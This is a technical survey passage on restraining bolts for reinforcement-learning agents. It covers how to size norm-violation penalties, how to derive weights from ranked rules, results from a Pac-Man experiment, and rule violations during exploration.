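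Even rare labeling errors add up over an episode. Parac and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels at random on a simple grid, where one task was to visit three objects in a set order while avoiding all triangles. Agents that took the labels as true succeeded in 70% of episodes, and agents with the full method succeeded in 85%. Both succeeded in 95% when the labels came straight from the model. These are rates of task completion, so they do not show how many of the failures involved touching a triangle.

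The full method also requires estimates of how often the model misses each fluent and how often it reports one that isn't there. Parac and colleagues estimate these rates by comparing the model's labels with the true ones on a set of recorded runs. A designer using this method for a bolt would therefore need at least some recordings from the party for which somebody had checked the guests' ages.

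## Calculating the size of the penalty

If a bolt's penalty is too low, the robot won't obey, even if the bolt reads every fluent correctly. The smallest penalty that works depends on more than the order of magnitude of the task rewards, which De Giacomo and colleagues expected to be enough for setting the scale.

### The break-even penalty

Suppose the agent can either keep a rule or do something more profitable that may break it. Let $g$ be the discounted task reward it gives up by complying. If it takes the profitable course, a violation occurs $k$ steps later with probability $p$, and the bolt deducts $r$. The values of the two courses are related by

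$$V_{\text{break}} = V_{\text{keep}} + g - p\,\gamma^k r$$

Keeping the rule is better if the last term exceeds $g$, which means

$$r > \frac{g}{p\,\gamma^k}$$

With $g = 5$, $p = 0.1$, $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the penalty must exceed $5 / (0.1 \times 0.599)$, or about 83.5. An agent that maximizes its expected return will still take the risk if the penalty is 80, even though that is 16 times the gain.

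The table gives the break-even penalty for other violations, with $g$ and $\gamma$ unchanged.

| Probability of a violation | Immediate | 10 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.4 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 83.5 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 835 | 6,498 |

Knowing the order of magnitude of the task reward is not enough to set the penalty, because the reward at stake is the same in all nine cases but the required penalty differs. A violation that is ten times rarer needs a penalty ten times larger, and every 14 steps of delay roughly double the required penalty. The probability of a rare violation is also the hardest to estimate, because a simulation produces few examples.

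The formula explains why the bolt's deduction of 10 was too small at the party where the robot cannot tell a guest's age. Beer earns 0.6 more than juice, so if 5% of guests are minors, the penalty must exceed $0.6 / 0.05 = 12$. With 1% minors, it would have to exceed 60.

Complying may also leave some risk, and then only the difference in risk counts. If it lowers the probability of a violation from 0.1 to 0.08, the first example needs a penalty of about 418 instead of 83.5. A general version of the formula appears in a proof by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. For one rule and one task, the weight on the rule must exceed

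$$\max_{s,\,\rho}\; \frac{V_{\text{task}}^{\rho}(s) - V_{\text{task}}^{\pi}(s)}{V_{\text{rule}}^{\pi}(s) - V_{\text{rule}}^{\rho}(s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy that keeps the rule as well as possible, and $\rho$ ranges over the policies that keep it less well. If the rule's reward is −1 per violation, the numerator is the task value lost by complying, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of violations that complying prevents. The penalty has to be large enough to offset the largest gain in task value per extra discounted violation anywhere in the environment.

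A designer who doesn't know $g$ can sometimes use a bound. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider deterministic environments where an accident can become inevitable before it happens, as when a car is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps between that point and the accident. After the accident, the agent loses $C$ at every step forever. They prove that the optimal policy avoids accidents whenever it can if

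$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards for one step. The delay again enters as $1/\gamma^H$. The bound does not carry over directly to a bolt, because a bolted agent can go on earning task rewards after a violation.

### Too small or too large

If the penalty is below break-even, the agent still gets a higher return by violating the constraint, even after the penalty. A penalty just above break-even is not much safer in practice. In the first example, a penalty of 84 makes compliance better by only 0.03, and an error of that size in the learned estimates is enough to reverse the agent's choice. A penalty of 167 raises that margin to 5.

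In theory, the designer can choose a very large penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, for rules about which states to avoid, that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe without making them worse at the task than other safe controllers. But in *ROSARL* (2023), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues found that large penalties made training take longer. They trained an agent to cross a grid with a patch of lava, replacing one action in four with a random one, and varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to 5.

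They also derive a penalty meant to be just large enough for any task whose rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. When an unsafe state ends the episode and there is no discounting, its size is

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

unless the lowest task reward is already worse than that. $D$ is the longest time that any policy can be expected to take to end the episode. $C$, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In their smallest example, each step costs 1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two. If actions always work, $D = 2$ and $C = 1$, and the agent heads for the goal once the penalty exceeds 2. As its actions become less reliable, $C$ approaches zero and the required penalty grows without limit. A particular task may need less. If the steps to the goal cost nothing, for instance, any penalty above zero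 will do.

A very large penalty has a further drawback when the agent learns with Sarsa, whose value estimates account for the random moves the agent makes during training. The agent learns to avoid any place where a random move could break the bolt's rule, even though it will make no random moves after training.

The other drawback comes from false alarms. At the party where minors have their own table, suppose the bolt detects a fraction $d$ of violations and wrongly penalizes a fraction $f$ of the beers served to adults. The robot serves juice to minors and beer to adults only if

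$$\frac{0.6}{d} < r < \frac{0.6}{f}$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the penalty must lie between 0.67 and 12. Above 12, the robot serves juice to everyone.

### Ranking the rules instead of pricing them

A designer may find it easier to rank rules by importance than to set a penalty for each. The ordered normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on multi-objective learning, contains a violation specification for each rule and a strict order of priority, but no penalty weights. An algorithm calculates those before training.

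Each rule becomes an objective with its own reward, which is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The task reward is one more objective, with weight 1. The agent learns from the weighted sum of these rewards. Each rule's weight is its penalty $r_i$, so the total is the same as in the earlier normative bolt, but the designer now specifies the desired policy through the ranking, and the weights follow from it.

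Strict priority first keeps only the policies with the lowest expected discounted number of violations of the top rule. Among these, it keeps the policies with the lowest expected discounted number of violations of the next rule, and so on down the list. Task reward is used only to choose among the policies that remain. A gain on a lower rule therefore cannot make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one.

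Neufeld and colleagues prove four theorems about this scheme.

| Theorem | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A policy that is optimal for every rule separately minimizes the discounted violations of each | Such a policy exists |
| 2 | Such a policy exists | Every state offers an action that is optimal for all the rules |
| 3 | A policy that respects the ranking exists | None beyond the general set-up |
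| 4 | Every policy that is optimal for the weighted sum respects the ranking | The weights come from the calculation described below |

Theorem 1 nearly restates its definitions. The condition in Theorem 2 excludes dilemmas, in which keeping one rule means breaking another. Theorem 3 removes that condition, because the ranking resolves any dilemma. Theorem 4 connects the ranking to training, but it covers only agents that reach an optimal policy.

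Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that finite weights can always enforce a strict ranking of objectives if the environment has finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so the ratio in their formula has a largest value. For more than two objectives, they first find weights that rank all but the top one, combine those lower objectives into a single objective, and apply the formula again.

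### From the ranking to the weights

The calculation begins with convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration computes a single number for each state, the highest expected return from that state. The convex hull version computes a set of vectors for each state, and each vector has one entry per objective. The set covers every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the objectives.

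Suppose the robot has three possible policies at a party:

| Policy | Discounted violations | Task reward | Value with penalty $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 0 | 6 | $6$ |
| Sometimes comply | 0.5 | 7 | $7 - 0.5r$ |
| Never comply | 1 | 10 | $10 - r$ |

"Sometimes comply" is never the best choice, because it beats "always comply" only if $r$ is below 2 and "never comply" only if $r$ is above 6. The convex hull therefore contains just the other two policies, and "always comply" is best once $r$ exceeds 4.

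To build these sets, the algorithm works backwards from later rewards, as ordinary value iteration does. For each action, it multiplies the vectors of the possible next states by $\gamma$, averages them by transition probability, and adds the action's immediate rewards. It then merges the sets for all actions and discards any vector that no choice of weights makes optimal. Neufeld and colleagues keep only the part of the hull where every rule has a positive weight and the task has weight 1.

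Software next picks out the vector that the ranking puts first, which belongs to the desired policy $\pi^*$. A linear program, a standard method for minimizing a sum under linear constraints, then finds the weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & r_1 + \dots + r_N \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi^*}(s) \ge \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi}(s) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other } \pi \text{ in the hull and every state } s \\
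& r_i > 0
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\vec{w} = (r_1, \dots, r_N, 1)$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin by which $\pi^*$ must outperform other policies. If every episode starts in the same state, the constraints for that state are enough. The program finds the combination of weights with the smallest sum that satisfies the constraints.

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which the original bolt was designed not to need, so the designer has to take them from a simulator or estimate them. Once the designer has computed the hull, they could also get the desired policy from the same calculation, without training an agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead take the position of someone who designs an environment and wants any agent that learns there by ordinary methods to end up with the right policy. They look for small weights because they assume that the designer gives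 something up to provide incentives.

### Why the more important rule got the smaller weight

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method by giving the merchant two rules. The higher-priority rule was to reach the market before sunset, and the other was to stay out of dangerous areas. The rules conflict because every route to the market crosses at least one dangerous area. With only the danger rule, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both rules, it crossed one dangerous area, arrived on time, and avoided a second dangerous area even though the route through it had more resources.

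The calculated weights were 15.5 for the market rule and 57.5 for the danger rule. A simplified merchant shows how the more important rule can end up with the smaller weight. Suppose it has three options, with the effects of discounting already included in the numbers:

| Option | Task reward | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short route | 40 | 0 | 1 |
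| Rich route | 100 | 0 | 2 |

The short route ranks first. For it to beat the rich route by 1, the danger weight must be at least 61, because the rich route earns an extra 60 from its second dangerous area. The short route is then worth $40 - 61 = -21$, so staying at home must be worth −22 or less, which requires a market weight of at least 22. The market weight can be small because the task already rewards going to the market, but the danger weight has to be large because the task also rewards danger.

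A weight therefore measures how much the rule conflicts with the agent's other incentives and is little guide to the rule's importance. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report a similar result for a simulated car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above reaching its destination. Their method gives safety a weight of 0.55 and comfort 0.75. Since both rewards are −10 per incident, the car loses 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bumpy area, even though safety ranks higher. It still learns to avoid both.

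The simplified merchant also shows why a designer should not adjust the weights by hand afterwards. If the danger weight rises from 61 to 100 while the market weight stays at 22, the short route is worth −60 and the merchant stays at home, breaking the top rule. Doubling both weights has the same effect, since the short route is then worth −82 and staying at home −44. The designer can instead raise the margin $\varepsilon$ in the linear program. With a margin of 10, the weights become 70 for danger and 40 for the market, and the short route is worth 10 more than the alternative in both comparisons. Raising only the top rule's weight is always harmless, because no policy does better on that rule than the one the ranking selects.

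Many combinations of weights lead to the same behaviour. When Neufeld and colleagues returned to the merchant in 2026 and searched for weights by sampling, they found different weights that produced the same policy.

### The cost of the calculation

For the merchant's two conflicting rules, the calculation took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. Nearly every agent policy could in principle be optimal for some weights, so the hull can contain as many as $|A|^{|S'|}$ policies, where $|S'|$ is the number of states in the product MDP. Each automaton multiplies this exponent. In practice the hull is usually far smaller, and software can leave out combinations of states that never occur.

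Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how the required computation grows with the number of objectives. They used an artificial grid world with one dimension per objective and seven cells along each dimension, so adding an objective also adds states.

| Objectives | States | Time for the convex hull | Time for the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
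| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 0.004 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 0.006 seconds |

Computing the hull takes almost all the time. The hull does not depend on the ranking, so a designer who changes the priorities only has to pick a different policy and solve the linear program again.

### Suspending a rule after training

An ordered bolt also lets the designer switch rules on and off in a trained agent. During training, the agent learns a separate Q-function for each rule and one for the task. Afterwards, it chooses the action with the highest value of

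$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_i r_i\,f_i(t)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is 1 if rule $i$ is in force at time $t$ and 0 if it is not. The remaining rules may need new weights from the linear program, but nobody has to compute the hull again.

Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated this with the ban on extracting wood, for which they calculated a weight of 88.1. The exception for a merchant without wood now applied only from step 15. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and left the later trees alone.

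Switching off a rule doesn't always produce the best behaviour under the remaining rules. Each Q-function estimates what will follow if the agent takes an action and then returns to its learned policy, which obeyed all the rules. Suppose the designer lifts the danger rule and the richest rocks lie beyond two dangerous areas. The task estimate for entering the first area is still based on the merchant turning back before the second, so the merchant may never enter it. If its estimates are accurate, the merchant will do at least as well under the remaining rules as it did before, but it may do worse than a merchant retrained under those rules.

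### Later violations count for less

The theorems concern the discounted number of violations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation at step 20 counts about 0.12 times as much as an immediate one, so a policy that breaks the rule eight times at step 20 ranks above one that breaks it once immediately. A policy can therefore satisfy the theorems and still break the rule more often than necessary.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, also discount violations to keep the total penalty finite, but they call the practice debatable. Discounting makes sense for money, which is worth more the sooner it arrives, but it is hard to see why serving wine to a minor should matter less at the end of a party than at the start.

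Discounting also gives the agent a reason to put off violations it cannot avoid. A merchant that must cross one dangerous area, and has time to spare before sunset, lowers its discounted count of violations by waiting at home first. Because task reward comes last in the ranking, the policy that waits ranks highest. The penalty therefore causes the stalling that the normative bolt was meant to prevent.

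A discount factor close to 1 reduces both problems, though the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's task. If every episode has a fixed maximum length, the designer can also omit discounting, since the number of violations is then finite.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority causes a more serious problem when an agent cannot do its task without some risk. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose top rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some chance of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so strict priority keeps the car there, however small the risk and however useful the trip.

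Calculating the weights does not prevent this. If a trip is worth 5 and the probability of a collision is one in a million, the break-even formula without discounting gives a penalty of 5 million, and the linear program will return a weight at least that large. If a designer set the penalty at 1 million by hand, the car would make this trip but refuse one with ten times the risk. This behavior is closer to what most owners want, and no strict ranking of the two objectives can express it. Similarly, if the robot at the party can't tell guests' ages and one guest in a thousand is a minor, giving the alcohol rule strict priority makes it serve everyone juice.

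Neufeld and colleagues respond by loosening the ranking, so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked rule can outweigh a slight loss on a higher-ranked one. An ordered bolt also tolerates only violations that the rules themselves provide for, a limitation that the value-based bolt in Tulcan's 2026 thesis addresses. Tulcan tests the ordered and value-based bolts in case studies with conditional, conflicting and contrary-to-duty norms, and compares them with the original and normative bolts.

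Another way to relax strict priority is to set a threshold for each objective. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes this approach in other work by Neufeld, where the agent keeps separate Q-functions for violations and task reward and compares them each time it acts. Under strict priority, it would keep only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then choose the most rewarding of these. With a threshold, it keeps every action whose expected violations are low enough, so the car can leave the garage. The method needs no penalty weights, but the designer has to decide how much risk of a collision is acceptable.

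## Searching for penalties in a large environment: the Pac-Man study

The merchant's map was small enough for the penalties to be calculated exactly. In their 2026 paper on deep learning, Neufeld and colleagues apply the normative bolt to a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, where this is infeasible. The maze has 55 food pellets, each either present or eaten, so the pellets alone allow up to $2^{55}$ combinations, about 36 quadrillion. The researchers therefore use neural networks instead of a table of values, and search for the penalties by trial.

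### The maze and the rules

Pac-Man moves through a 5×18 maze in which a blue and an orange ghost wander at random. It earns 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 point per step. It wins the game by eating all the food, which earns 500 points. Running into a ghost ends the game with a loss of 500 points. Two power pellets each make the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795: 550 for the food, 500 for winning and 800 for eating ghosts four times, minus 55 points for 55 steps.

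The study uses four norms. In the formulas, $e$ means that Pac-Man has just eaten a ghost and $e_{blue}$ that the ghost was blue.

| Norm | Content | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No ghosts | Never eat a ghost | violation: $\Diamond e$ |
| Blue exception | Eating the blue ghost is allowed | exception: $\Diamond e_{blue}$ |
| Early ghost | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | violation: $\Diamond(\text{score}_0 \land (\lnot e\;U\;\text{score}_{100}))$ |
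| Stop | After eating a ghost, stand still for a turn | violation: $\Diamond(e \land \lnot\text{stop})$ |

The early-ghost rule leaves little time to eat a ghost, because each pellet adds at most 9 points after the step penalty, and twelve in a row take the score past 100. The printed formula is even stricter. It treats a ghost eaten at the step when the score reaches 100 as too late, and the 200 points for eating a ghost will normally push the score past 100 at that same step. The low violation rates in the results suggest that the program counts such a ghost as in time.

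The early-ghost rule conflicts with the no-ghosts rule and takes priority over it, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost early and then no more. Adding the blue exception removes the conflict, because eating a blue ghost early satisfies both rules.

### Attaching the bolt to a neural network

Neufeld and colleagues train their agents with two standard algorithms. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action. Training moves these estimates towards the same target as in ordinary Q-learning, using steps drawn at random from a large memory of recent play.

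Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and $A$ estimates how much better the action is than the policy's average, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The "clip" function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. A good action becomes more likely, but raising its probability by more than a factor of $1+\epsilon$ in one update brings no further gain. This limit keeps training stable. The bolt changes only the agent's input and reward, so it works with either algorithm.

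In the main experiments, the agent receives 83 features of the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, plus one input for each automaton state. Under the early-ghost rule, these extra inputs indicate whether the agent still has to eat a ghost.

A second version learns from pictures of the screen. Software converts them to greyscale, shrinks them to a third of their height and width, and stacks two consecutive frames so that the network can detect motion. Three convolutional layers pick out local patterns in the stacked frames. Two further layers then combine these patterns with the automaton inputs, which bypass the convolutional layers.

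### A hundred trials per rule set

With hand-picked penalties, Neufeld and colleagues first worked out which algorithm and how much training suited each set of rules. DQN needed 2.5 million steps for the no-ghosts rule, while PPO needed 20 million for the two conflicting rules. Then they ran 100 trials per rule set. In each trial, an optimization program proposed penalties between 50 and 5,000, guided by the results so far. The team trained five policies with those penalties, let each play 1,000 games, and scored the averages with

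$$\zeta = \frac{\text{game score}}{\text{maximum score}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\left(1 - \frac{\text{violations of rule } i}{\text{maximum violations of rule } i}\right)$$

Here $w(i)$ is the rank of rule $i$. More important rules have higher numbers, and two rules may share a rank. The agent never receives $\zeta$, which is used only to choose among penalties.

The number $b$ determines how strictly the ranking applies. For example, one set of penalties might lead the agent to commit 10% of the possible violations of both the top rule and the lower one, while another leads to 8% for the top rule and 50% for the lower. Under strict priority, the second set is better. With weights of $b^2$ and $b$, the second set gains $0.02\,b^2$ and loses $0.4\,b$, so it scores better only if $b$ exceeds 20 (leaving the game score aside). Neufeld and colleagues used $b = 10$, so one percentage point on the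 top rule counts as much as ten on the lower.

The task still ranks far below both rules. At $b = 10$, one percentage point on the lower rule is worth about 180 points of game score, and one on the top rule is worth as much as the maximum score of 1,795. The ranking is softer between the rules, but the phrase "weakened priority" might suggest that the task counts for more than it does. A designer who needs the agent to complete its task, such as a car that must leave the garage, would probably need a smaller $b$ or a different formula.

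Since $b$ is not used in training, a designer can rescore the same 100 trials for any other value. Neufeld and colleagues did this for the early-ghost rule combined with the no-ghosts rule and the blue exception. The best penalties changed when $b$ reached about 6.9, 11.5 and 61. Raising $b$ improved compliance with the early-ghost rule only slightly, but the agent ate many more orange ghosts and so scored higher.

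For the no-ghosts rule alone, the search selected a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost. As the penalty rose, violations and game score both fell and then levelled off.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps took around five hours on a single processor core, so 100 trials of five policies take about 2,500 core-hours in total. The search also lacks the exact calculation's guarantee, because it can only return the best penalties it has tried.

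### What it costs to spare the ghosts

For the final results, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies for each combination of rules and algorithm and had each policy play 10,000 games. The table gives averages per game. Its last column subtracts 200 points for every ghost eaten, to separate the reward affected by the rule from the rest of the score.

| Rules | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts | Allowed ghosts | Games won | Score | Score without ghosts |
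|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | – | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 | 748 |
| None | PPO | – | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 | 770 |
| No ghosts | DQN | 0.0089 | – | 93% | 869 | 867 |
| No ghosts | PPO | 0.0048 | – | 89% | 839 | 838 |
| No ghosts except blue | DQN | 0.053 | 1.90 | 90% | 1,214 | 822 |
| No ghosts except blue | PPO | 0.024 | 0.73 | 88% | 963 | 812 |

Under the no-ghosts rule, the DQN agent ate a ghost about once in 112 games, and its score fell by 621 points. It lost 741 points from ghosts but gained about 119 from everything else. Most of this gain came from winning more often. A win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, so nine more wins in a hundred games add about 89 points per game. Perhaps the agent won more because it didn't hunt ghosts and so was less often next to one when the ghost stopped being scared, although the study doesn't test this.

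The 42% drop in score is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent still plays. The rule is also fairly easy to follow, since Pac-Man can finish the game without touching a ghost.

PPO ate fewer blue ghosts under the rules with the blue exception, even though they explicitly allowed it to eat them. It ate 1.82 per game without rules and 0.73 with the exception, giving up about 217 points of permitted reward. Neufeld and colleagues think the choice of features makes it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. With the same features, DQN ate nearly every blue ghost it could, but also twice as many orange ones as PPO.

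The early-ghost rule on its own lowers the score only slightly, because it mostly requires the agent to do sooner what it would do anyway. With the bolt, the share of games in which PPO broke the rule fell from 73% to 5.6%, and its score dropped by 57 points. For DQN, the share fell from 65% to 12% and the score dropped by 52 points.

### Two rules that conflict

The next table covers the combinations that include both the early-ghost and the no-ghosts rule. For each combination, Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties with only one algorithm and then reused them for the other.

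| Further norm | Algorithm | Penalties tuned for | Early-ghost rule broken | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | PPO | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| None | PPO | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Blue exception | DQN | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Blue exception | PPO | DQN | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Stop | DQN | PPO | 12% | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
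| Stop | PPO | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

With only the two conflicting rules, PPO nearly follows their ranking. It eats about one ghost per game, as the higher-ranked rule requires, and more than one in only 5.6% of games. Excluding ghost points, it scores 702, compared with 770 for the agent with no rules, so the rules here reduce its score from ordinary play by 67 points, in addition to the ghost points it gives up.

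DQN fails, and its violation rates understate how badly. It broke the early-ghost rule in 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game, so it can have fulfilled the rule in at most 9%. In at least half of its games, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor broke the rule, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. The agent avoided a violation in those games because it played too badly to reach the rule's deadline.

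DQN was playing with penalties tuned for PPO, so its result does not show that it cannot handle the conflict. DQN had also done much worse than PPO with the earlier hand-picked penalties, but once the stop rule was added, with a new set of penalties, it won 77% of its games and ate an average of 0.86 ghosts. This suggests that the penalties caused much of the trouble, so penalties found for one learning algorithm may not work for another.

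The stop rule itself gave no difficulty. DQN never broke it, and PPO did so about three times in a thousand games.

The search also appears to be noisy. For the combination with the blue exception, Neufeld and colleagues report a second set of penalties, under which DQN broke the early-ghost rule in 7.8% of games instead of 17% and ate an average of 0.05 orange ghosts instead of 0.21, but scored 41 points lower. The second set is better under the formula for $\zeta$ at every $b$ of 1 or more, so the search either never tried it or rated it too low. Five policies per trial may be too few to rank the candidates reliably.

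### Learning from pictures

DQN learned the no-ghosts rule even better from pictures than from features, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game, or about one every 1,100 games. It won 88% of games and scored 837. With the blue exception, it ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, roughly twice as many as when it learned from features. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the ghosts' colours, which become very pale when the ghosts are scared. Converting the pictures to grey probably did not help.

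Policies trained in the same way differed widely on the early-ghost rule. On average they broke it in 14% of games and won 65%, but the best one broke it in 7% and won 86%. When this rule conflicted with the no-ghosts rule, training from pictures produced no good policies. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it. Extra rewards for progress, like those De Giacomo's team computed from the automaton, might help, but Neufeld and colleagues expect they would need to be adapted to norms.

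Even in these experiments, the bolt uses labels from the game instead of the pictures. These labels are always correct about whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost and which one. Neufeld and colleagues call this a strong assumption for many real problems.

### Other methods and other environments

Two earlier methods had been tried on the same rules. Adam and Eiter repair a trained agent's choices by planning a few steps ahead (*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues use such repairs during training (*OFTEN-DEEPRL*, 2025). Neufeld and colleagues compare their own results with published figures for both.

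| Method | No ghosts: violations | No ghosts: score | Except blue: violations | Except blue: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Repair by planning | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolt clearly performs better on the no-ghosts rule. With the blue exception, neither method is clearly better, since OFTEN-DEEPRL has fewer violations than the bolt with DQN and a higher score than the bolt with PPO. The bolt also had more training, but unlike the planning methods, it doesn't need a model of the game.

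The maze also affects the results. On a 20×11 maze with two ghosts, Adam and Eiter reached about 0.02 ghosts per game with the same repair method that averages 0.19 here. Neufeld et al. proved in *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies* (2022) that, with two ghosts, Pac-Man has no safe move only when they close in from both sides or when one blocks the only way out. Larger mazes make such traps easier to avoid.

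All these figures come from one game with at most three norms at a time, and the trade-off between reward and compliance can be far worse elsewhere. *NormGym* (2026) tests agents on norms they are not told. Without penalties, a DQN agent completed its task in every episode on a layout it had trained on, and it also kept the norm in 6.7% of episodes. With 20 points deducted per violation and 5 per collision, it completed the task in only 10.7% of episodes, and in 8.0% of episodes it both completed the task and kept the norm. Both deductions were introduced together, so the norm penalty may not be the only cause of the drop. The Pac-Man agent also has an easier job, because its input includes the ghosts and it receives the duties in force from the bolt.

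## Violations during training

The Pac-Man study measured violation rates after training. An agent usually breaks a rule more often during training, because it learns about the rule by breaking it. This is harmless in a game, but a robot learning at a real party would serve wine to children. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* notes that violations on physical robots can also interrupt learning and force a person to step in.

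### Why the agent has to break the rule first

The agent learns about a penalty only when the bolt deducts it. At the party where minors have their own table, serving beer there earns −9 after the penalty and serving juice earns 0.4. With all estimates starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, serving one beer lowers the robot's estimate for beer at that table to −4.5, and it will choose beer there again only at random. One violation is enough in this case, but a robot using a Q-table may have to repeat the mistake in each state where it could serve a minor. If only one attempt in ten leads to a violation, the robot needs about ten attempts on average to discover the penalty.

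The robot could also avoid the violation by luck. If it happens to serve juice first, the estimate for juice rises to 0.2, and a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries beer. But that robot would not try beer at the adults' tables either, where beer earns more. The robot has to explore to learn its task, and exploring also leads it to try the forbidden actions.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) illustrates the general difficulty using an example with two actions, one with an unbounded positive reward and the other with an unbounded negative reward. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which is which without trying one. Safe exploration methods therefore assume something in advance, such as full knowledge of the constraint or a fallback action that is always safe.

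For rules about the past, the automaton can help the robot learn about some violations without committing them. When the robot serves Anna her first drink, the bolt has the fluents for that step, so it can also compute what would have happened from every other automaton state, including those in which Anna has already had a drink. If the bolt passes these results on, the robot can learn from one permitted delivery that a second would bring a penalty. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses updates of this kind. In its tests on a grid world with a 22-state automaton, the agent learned more slowly and broke the rule more often without these updates. They don't help with the alcohol rule, which depends on who is at the table now.

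### The floor that exploration sets

An agent that explores at random keeps breaking the rule even after it has learned it. With an exploration rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in De Giacomo's experiments, and four actions of which one is forbidden, the chance of a random violation at each exposed step is

$$\frac{0.2}{4} = 0.05$$

Ten exposed steps in an episode give $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ expected violations, and the chance of at least one is

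$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A larger penalty does not change the number of violations caused by random exploration, because random choices ignore the agent's value estimates. The agent can reduce these violations only by spending fewer steps in states where a forbidden action is available. Sarsa gives it a reason to avoid those states because its value estimates account for random moves, while Q-learning's do not.

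Designers often reduce $\varepsilon$ as training goes on. The table gives the expected number of random violations over 10,000 episodes with ten exposed steps each. It excludes violations that the agent commits because its estimates are still wrong.

| Exploration rate | Expected random violations |
|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 5,000 |
| 0.01 throughout | 250 |
| Falls evenly from 0.2 to 0 over the first 1,000 episodes | 250 |
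| $0.2/n$ in episode $n$ | 4.9 |

The last schedule looks best but gives the agent little chance to learn. If an episode has 100 steps, the agent takes only about 196 random actions in all 10,000 episodes, while a robot with 500 states and four actions has 2,000 state-action pairs to try. Avoiding violations also conflicts with the standard proof that Q-learning finds an optimal policy, which assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including forbidden ones.

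PPO has no fixed minimum violation rate, because it draws actions from learned probabilities that can fall towards zero, though in practice they may not fall far enough. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), averaged over five runs, a PPO agent without protection reached a reasonable reward on a grid with lava but kept committing violations throughout training.

### Ending the episode at a violation

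Many experiments, including De Giacomo's, end the episode when the agent breaks the rule, which limits the agent to one violation per episode. In the example with ten exposed steps, this lowers the expected number of violations only from 0.5 to 0.40, but it helps more when an agent would otherwise repeat a violation at every step.

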